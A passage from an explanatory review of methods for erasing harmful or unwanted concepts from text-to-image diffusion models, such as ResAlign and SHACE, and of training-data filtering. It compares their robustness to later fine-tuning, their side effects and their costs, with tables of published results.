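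Each simulated run uses randomly chosen data, learning rate, optimiser and number of steps (from 5 to 30), and trains either all the weights or a LoRA. This variety reduced harmful images more than adding the simulated run itself did. With the erasing and preserving terms alone, the rate of harmful images after later fine-tuning was 22.7%. Adding the simulated run with a fixed set-up lowered it to 18.3%, varying the data lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the other settings lowered it to 1.9%.

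Li, Gu and colleagues explain the effect in terms of flat regions. If fine-tuning shifts the weights by a small random amount, L_harm rises on average in proportion to the sum of its curvatures in all directions. Penalising the rise therefore steers the model towards weights around which the harm stays low. A shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 when the curvature is 100, but by only 0.005 when it is 1. Actual fine-tuning doesn't move weights at random, so this gives reason to expect some protection but doesn't guarantee it.

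The method was tested by fine-tuning all the weights for 200 steps on harmless pictures from DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. The table gives the share of generated images in which NudeNet found sexual content. The FID scores are for the models before fine-tuning.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 35.98% | n/a | n/a | 16.90 |
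| ESD | 6.77% | 16.61% | 22.09% | 16.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.83% | 10.38% | 29.75% | 18.31 |
| Meta-unlearning | n/a | 11.28% | 15.15% | n/a |
| ResAlign | 0.14% | 1.86% | 6.87% | 18.18 |

Testing an edit only with prompts can miss its vulnerability to fine-tuning. AdvUnlearn was trained against adversarial prompts, but 200 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary pictures undid most of the removal. ResAlign did far better than the others on this measure. The gap after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB was smaller with a second classifier and a different set of prompts, which found 5.5% of images unsafe for ResAlign and 8.2% for ESD.

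ResAlign's removal also survived when users taught the model new subjects with DreamBooth and three other personalisation methods, two of which its training had not included. The rate stayed at or below 0.5%, and the models learned the new subjects almost as well as the unedited model. Training ResAlign takes about an hour on an A100 processor.

Its main drawback is that gradient ascent can turn the response to a harmful or related prompt into a distorted mosaic. Replacing L_harm with ESD's loss should give more sensible pictures but weakens the edit. With ESD's loss, the rate was 6.1% before fine-tuning and 8.2% or 11.8% afterwards. This is a smaller rebound than ESD's own, but the test used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

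### Leaving stable attention heads alone

ResAlign's protection depends on how closely the fine-tuning it simulates matches what users do later. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this dependence by choosing more carefully where to store the edit. Their new method, SHACE, adds a restriction to the training of TICoE, which they also developed.

An attention layer usually runs several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own slice of the query, key and value vectors. Fine-tuning changes some heads much more than others. When the team fine-tuned models after erasing a concept, the heads that usually change least ended up closest to their state in the original model. The team reasons that an edit stored in those heads is likely to be lost, so SHACE leaves them untouched and edits other heads instead.

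To find the stable heads, they fine-tune the original model on concepts unrelated to the target, using DreamBooth, LoRA and a third method, Custom Diffusion. They compare each head's outputs before and after in two ways:

- **Direction.** The program finds the r main directions in which the head's outputs vary, and stores them as the columns of U₀ before fine-tuning and U afterwards. The similarity is ‖U₀ᵀU‖²/r, where the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. It is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. If r = 1 and fine-tuning turns the direction by 30 degrees, it is 0.75.
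- **Size.** If the average length of the outputs changes from m₀ to m, the deviation is |log(m/m₀)|. Halving and doubling both give 0.69.

A combined score is higher for heads with high similarity, small deviations and little fluctuation during fine-tuning. SHACE protects the 30 highest-scoring heads in the cross-attention layers. During erasure, it sets the gradient to zero for those heads' rows in the query, key and value matrices and their columns in the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, leaving all other entries free to change.

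In their main test, Li, Xiong and colleagues erased guns from each model and then fine-tuned it on four pictures of a particular dog. Each cell gives the share of images that showed a gun, first with ordinary prompts and then with adversarial prompts found by UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Method | No fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% / 20% | 24% / 51% | 6% / 60% | 10% / 46% |
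| UCE | 8% / 36% | 10% / 48% | 10% / 42% | 14% / 56% |
| ResAlign | 4% / 36% | 8% / 56% | 4% / 36% | 8% / 34% |
| SHACE | 0% / 10% | 6% / 16% | 2% / 18% | 2% / 22% |

Fine-tuning on pictures that showed only a dog brought back the guns that ESD had removed. With ordinary prompts, SHACE does only slightly better than ResAlign. All of those rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 images per test, so the difference between 6% and 8% would be a single image. SHACE's lead is much larger under adversarial prompts. SHACE also did better after fine-tuning with BOFT and LoHa, two methods it had not used to select its heads. Guns then appeared in 4% of SHACE's images and 12% to 14% of ResAlign's. ResAlign's own experiments concerned sexual content, so a version that its developers had adapted to guns might have done better.

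The ablation supports protecting heads but gives less support to the reason for choosing these particular ones.

| Heads protected | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 4% | 34% / 44% |
| 30 most stable | 0% / 10% | 6% / 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% / 34% | 4% / 42% |
| 30 least stable | 0% / 28% | 4% / 38% |

Without protected heads, the edit was the most robust of all before fine-tuning and the weakest afterwards under ordinary prompts. But protecting 30 random heads, or even the least stable ones, prevented resurgence under ordinary prompts just as well as SHACE did. The choice of heads mattered only under adversarial prompts, and most of that difference existed before fine-tuning. If an edit fails because it changes the stable heads, protecting the least stable ones should have made resurgence worse. Perhaps restricting the edit to fewer weights helps regardless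 of which weights they are. Protecting 50 stable heads was no better than protecting 20, though, so the restriction doesn't have to be large.

### Deliberate relearning

None of these methods can guarantee that a concept stays erased if someone sets out to restore it. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is unsolved for every method that edits weights, including theirs. Li, Gu and colleagues think perfect resistance may be impossible, because diffusion models are good at learning new concepts from a few examples, and someone can teach the model the erased concept as if it were new. When they mixed sexual images into the fine-tuning data, ResAlign remained safer than the other methods at every proportion, but it also became less safe. Once a fifth or more of the data was harmful, most of the other methods were almost as unsafe as the unedited model.

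A developer who publishes weights can realistically aim to protect users who don't want to restore the concept, and to slow down those who do. ResAlign and SHACE protect the first group fairly well in tests so far, most of which involve a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on one subject or collection. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible if a user unknowingly brings harmful content back, the developer who promised a safe model or the person who retrained it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can settle part of this question by rerunning the original erasure tests on every model its customers produce.

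## Side effects, cost and the comparison with retraining

Most edits leave the model's weights with some ability to draw the target, and later fine-tuning can revive it. A new model trained on data without the target should have nothing to revive. No controlled experiment seems to have tested this directly by training the same large text-to-image model with and without a concept, then comparing the model trained without it to an edited copy of the other. The closest evidence comes from the small face generators described earlier, where retraining gave better pictures but removed less of the unwanted feature in three cases out of four. For larger models, the comparison has to rely on separate studies of editing and filtering.

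### What each approach costs

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) list the data and computing time used to train three image models. CommonCanvas-SC was trained on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Their own model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, was trained only on photographs, because they wanted to know whether a model can imitate paintings without being trained on them.

| Model | Training images | Hours on A100 processors |
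|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 600 million | 150,000 |
| CommonCanvas-SC | 30 million | 73,800 |
| Blank Canvas Diffusion | 9 million | 11,432 |

Even the shortest of these training runs took about 16,000 times as long as the 0.7 hours that ESD needs to erase one concept. Gandikota and colleagues report that a UCE edit takes less than a minute. The model from the shortest run is also worse than Stable Diffusion 1.4 at ordinary captions, with an FID on COCO of 23.60 compared with 12.54. Ren and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between COCO's pictures and the model's training data.

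Filtering also adds computing time, because a program has to inspect every training picture. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to search 34.3 million pictures for children, which took eight A100s nine days. At that rate, checking Stable Diffusion's 600 million pictures would take about 30,000 A100-hours, a fifth of the time spent on training.

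Fine-tuning requires more computation with each added concept, but damage to the model usually becomes a problem first. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase artists one after another, with 1,000 steps for each, the model deteriorated. Concept Ablation needs only 100 steps per concept, but its model deteriorated after 1,000 steps, or ten concepts. Closed-form edits, by contrast, handle a whole list in one calculation, although UCE's broke down somewhere above 100 artists.

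A training-data filter can look for many targets in one pass, so each extra target adds little work if the developer knows about it before training. Filtering out a target that comes up later requires training a new model. An artist who objects after release could therefore have the model edited the same day, but would have to wait for the next model to have their work filtered out of the training data.

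### Side effects of edits

Tests of erasure usually check the target's name and a few other concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) also tests sub-types of the target, related concepts and combinations with attributes. Its prompts cover 79 kinds of object in 11 groups, such as vehicles and furniture. They describe each object by size, colour and material, with three values for each attribute and the option to leave it out. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in all. Each model generated four images per prompt.

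The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, evaluated with CLIP. The first column covers prompts for the target and its variants, and the second covers all other concepts. The third covers prompts for two objects and shows how often the removed object's attribute appeared on the other object, which should have stayed the same. For example, after an edit to remove couches, the prompt "an image of a blue couch and a potted plant" could produce a blue plant.

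| Method | Target and its variants (lower is better) | Other concepts (higher is better) | Attribute on the wrong object (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

The edits worked less well the further a prompt was from the target's name. For example, models edited to remove birds no longer drew "a bird" but still drew "a red bird". The edits also damaged concepts that were meant to be kept, especially those closest to the target. Erasing "blue couch" left every edited model unable to draw a blue chair.

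Erasing a whole category by its name hardly worked. After edits to remove "vehicle", 91.6% to 95.4% of pictures for prompts such as "car" or "red car" still showed a vehicle, compared with 95.7% before. In seven of the 11 groups, the rate stayed above 80% for every method. This is expected of edits that act on a word's vector, because "car" has its own vector. A developer who wants to remove a category therefore has to list its members.

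Even a long list of variants may not be enough if they are all erased in a single edit. When Saha and colleagues erased couches and 63 variants this way, the models still drew couches. Erasing them one after another worked better, but it requires 64 edits for one object, and repeated edits tend to damage the rest of the model.

The attention maps show why attributes are misplaced. In a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird, the word "wooden" acts on the area of the bench before the edit. Once the edit has removed the bench, the word acts on the bird instead, and the model draws a wooden bird. The unedited model already made such mistakes in 35% of pictures, so the edits made an existing weakness worse. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) proposes a training-free method aimed at these problems. It reports reducing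 evasion through sub-types from 29.54 to 10.02 and roughly halving attribute leakage.

The losses among other concepts look too large to be typical. SPM preserved other concepts worse than any other method here, although it ranked among the best in most earlier tests. Saha and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, which may not suit all 79 objects.

### Damage that FID does not show

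A second study found much less damage from some of the same methods. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 methods or variants, then gave the models harmless prompts that combine several things, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The composition score in the next table averages results for eight skills, including colours, positions and counting. The "nudity removed" figures come from 200 I2P prompts.

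| Method | Nudity removed | Change in composition score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | n/a | n/a | 17.87 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | 18.34 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | 18.24 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | 18.04 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | 73.11 |

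The model edited with AdvUnlearn has almost the same FID as the unedited model. On another benchmark, it drew single objects correctly 93.1% of the time, slightly more often than before the edit, but its success rate with two objects fell from 35.1% to 19.9%.

Komaei Koma and colleagues' figures are less clear-cut than their conclusion that strong erasure consistently harms composition. ACE removed nearly all the nudity without lowering the average composition score, although its score for positions fell by 31%. The removal test also used ordinary prompts, and AdvUnlearn's extra damage may be a side effect of making the model resist adversarial ones.

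Edits do more damage to concepts close to the target. The team removed the nudity from the I2P prompts, changing "a naked man" to "a man", for example, and measured how well the images matched the new prompts. The score fell by 1.8% for UCE, 14.7% for ACE, 36.6% for MACE and 64.5% for AdvUnlearn. An edit against nudity can therefore make a model noticeably worse at drawing clothed people, which matters far more to most users than how well it draws unrelated objects such as bananas.

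### Side effects of filtering

Filtering also affects neighbouring concepts, because a picture of the target usually shows other things as well. The size of the effect depends on how many pictures the filter removes.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model from scratch several times, changing only the size of the training set and its share of unsafe pictures, a category that included violence, hate, nudity and self-harm. Only 1.2% of the original eight million pictures were unsafe, and removing them had no measurable effect on FID, on how well images matched their captions, or on a score that predicts human preferences.

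Creţu and colleagues had to remove far more training data. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. The team tested more than 20 ways of detecting children. The most sensitive found 93.9% of the children in a sample from one dataset, but also flagged 35.0% of the pictures without a child. Using it meant discarding 27.2% of that dataset.

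The models trained on the remaining data drew some related concepts differently. For the prompt "mother", they produced older women, presumably because photographs of younger mothers more often include their children. The model trained on the filtered version of the second dataset, which contains only pictures with faces, drew playgrounds less well and more often depicted women in the style of a painting. An overall measure of image quality barely reflected these changes.

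More precise filters gave mixed results. On the second dataset, mothers no longer looked older and women no longer looked painted. On the first, playgrounds became rarer and mothers more stylised. False alarms therefore explain only part of the bias, and the rest comes from removing the children themselves. Gandikota and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing toxic content introduced new biases and removing one kind of undesired content exposed another.

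### Why filtered models can still produce the target

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the best-known attempt to solve the problem by filtering training data. Its developers left out pictures with a high score for sexual content, but the model could still produce nudity. When Gandikota and colleagues compared it with an ESD-u edit of version 1.4, the edit reduced nudity more in every category that NudeNet detects. This is the closest available comparison of editing and retraining for a large model, but version 2.0 also has a different text encoder and a higher resolution, so the gap can't be attributed to filtering alone.

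Such failures happen partly because filters miss some of the unwanted pictures. A detector that finds 94% of them still leaves millions in a dataset of billions. Ren and colleagues searched captions for words related to art and then removed pictures that CLIP scored as similar to art. This reduced the share of pictures containing artwork from 3.15% to 0.71%, and most of what remained was sculptures, logos and installations.

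Friedrich and colleagues measured how unsafe pictures in the training data affect a model's output. They gave each model 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial prompts intended to produce unsafe images. With no flagged pictures in the training data, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. This rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. Almost all of the unsafe output came from the adversarial prompts. Safe prompts produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, whatever the training data.

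The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training set affected the output more than their number did. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of the output was unsafe when the training set held eight million pictures, and 26.2% was unsafe when it held one million. A filter that catches a fixed share of unsafe pictures should therefore work about as well on a large dataset as on a smaller one.

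The 16.6% is harder to explain, because that model was trained on no pictures that the filter flagged as unsafe. To check for missed examples, the team discarded every picture that any of four detectors flagged, 14.7% of the total, but 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. Training on real web pictures instead of AI-generated ones raised the figure to 23.1%. A text encoder designed for safety lowered it to 9.6%.

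The remaining ability probably comes from combining harmless parts. A model that can draw kitchen knives, frightened faces and red liquid has learned most of the parts of a violent scene. Creţu and colleagues tested this with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Their filter made such pictures harder to obtain, but a user could still get one in about a dozen attempts.

Filtering works when the target is absent from the training data and the model can't assemble it from other things. Stable Diffusion 1.4 predates the Pokémon character Sprigatito, and Creţu and colleagues could not get the model to draw it, even with 20 descriptions. They also cite a model whose developers removed all pictures of people from the training data, after which no prompt produced a person. Few companies would accept a model that can't draw people. Filtering therefore suits a particular face or character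 better than a broad category such as violence, provided the filter finds every example.

### Whether filtering lasts longer than an edit

The strongest evidence for the durability of filtering comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts on biology that could be misused. They tested this knowledge with a public set of questions, a harmless substitute for dangerous information. Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A more selective version passed such documents to a small classifier, which added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Neither filter noticeably reduced the model's other knowledge.

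For comparison, they edited the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method that trains LoRA adapters in several layers. The adapters leave the model's activations on harmless text unchanged, but make its activations on the unwanted topic perpendicular to the original ones. At first, filtering and circuit breaking were about equally effective. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

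Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text soon undid the circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models. Even training on the kind of biology texts that the filter had removed had only a limited effect on the filtered models, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times what earlier edits could withstand. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, but circuit breaking prevented this. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, though no model withstood fine-tuning together with a prompt that contained the answer.

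Image models differ in how much data someone needs to teach the missing concept. The biology dataset and its questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues think that the difficulty of collecting such texts may be a real obstacle. For an image model, a few pictures are enough:

- Ren and colleagues taught their art-free model the styles of 17 painters, using a LoRA and between 9 and 50 paintings for each. In a comparison of style, 76.2% of participants preferred the results to those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the painter's name.
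- Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 pictures of Sprigatito. It then drew the character wearing glasses, as requested, in 87 of 100 images.

Filtering therefore offers little protection against someone who deliberately adds a concept to an image model, but it should work better against accidental resurgence. After ESD erased 100 celebrities, fine-tuning on ten others brought back nearly all of the 100, because the model still contained their faces. A model trained without those faces could not learn them from pictures of other people.

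For broad categories, even this advantage is doubtful. Friedrich and colleagues took the model that had seen no flagged pictures and fine-tuned it on a small set of safe, real photographs. Its rate of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points. The photographs may have made the model better at realistic scenes in general, including unsafe ones, since they can't have restored something it had never learned. That would fit the higher rate among models trained on real pictures from the start.

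O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a similar distinction applies to language models. Filtering, they suggest, works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can display without any particular knowledge. By that reasoning, one person's face is closer to precise knowledge, and violence to a general tendency.

### What developers have done

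OpenAI and Stability AI took opposite approaches to releasing the first widely used image generators. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 without publishing its weights. The company reported that it had filtered sexual content from the training data, and that it blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names and checked the output. Four months later, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. The model's training data included a large amount of sexual material, and its main technical safeguard was a classifier that users could switch off.

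Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale, whereas modified versions of Stable Diffusion became common tools for this. This difference doesn't show how much filtering DALL-E 2's training data helped, because OpenAI also controlled every request. For open video models, they recommend both filtering the training data and adding safeguards afterwards. They found that a few models account for most of the sexual video content on the sites they examined, so a few developers' decisions have a large effect.

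Creţu and colleagues note that OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have since pledged to follow the child-safety recommendations on training data. But when Friedrich and colleagues gave the same prompts to 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026, they found that the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. Newer models follow prompts more closely, which may account for some of the increase.

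Outsiders have little way to judge the filtering that companies say they do. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading AI developers had publicly mentioned removing harmful content from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.
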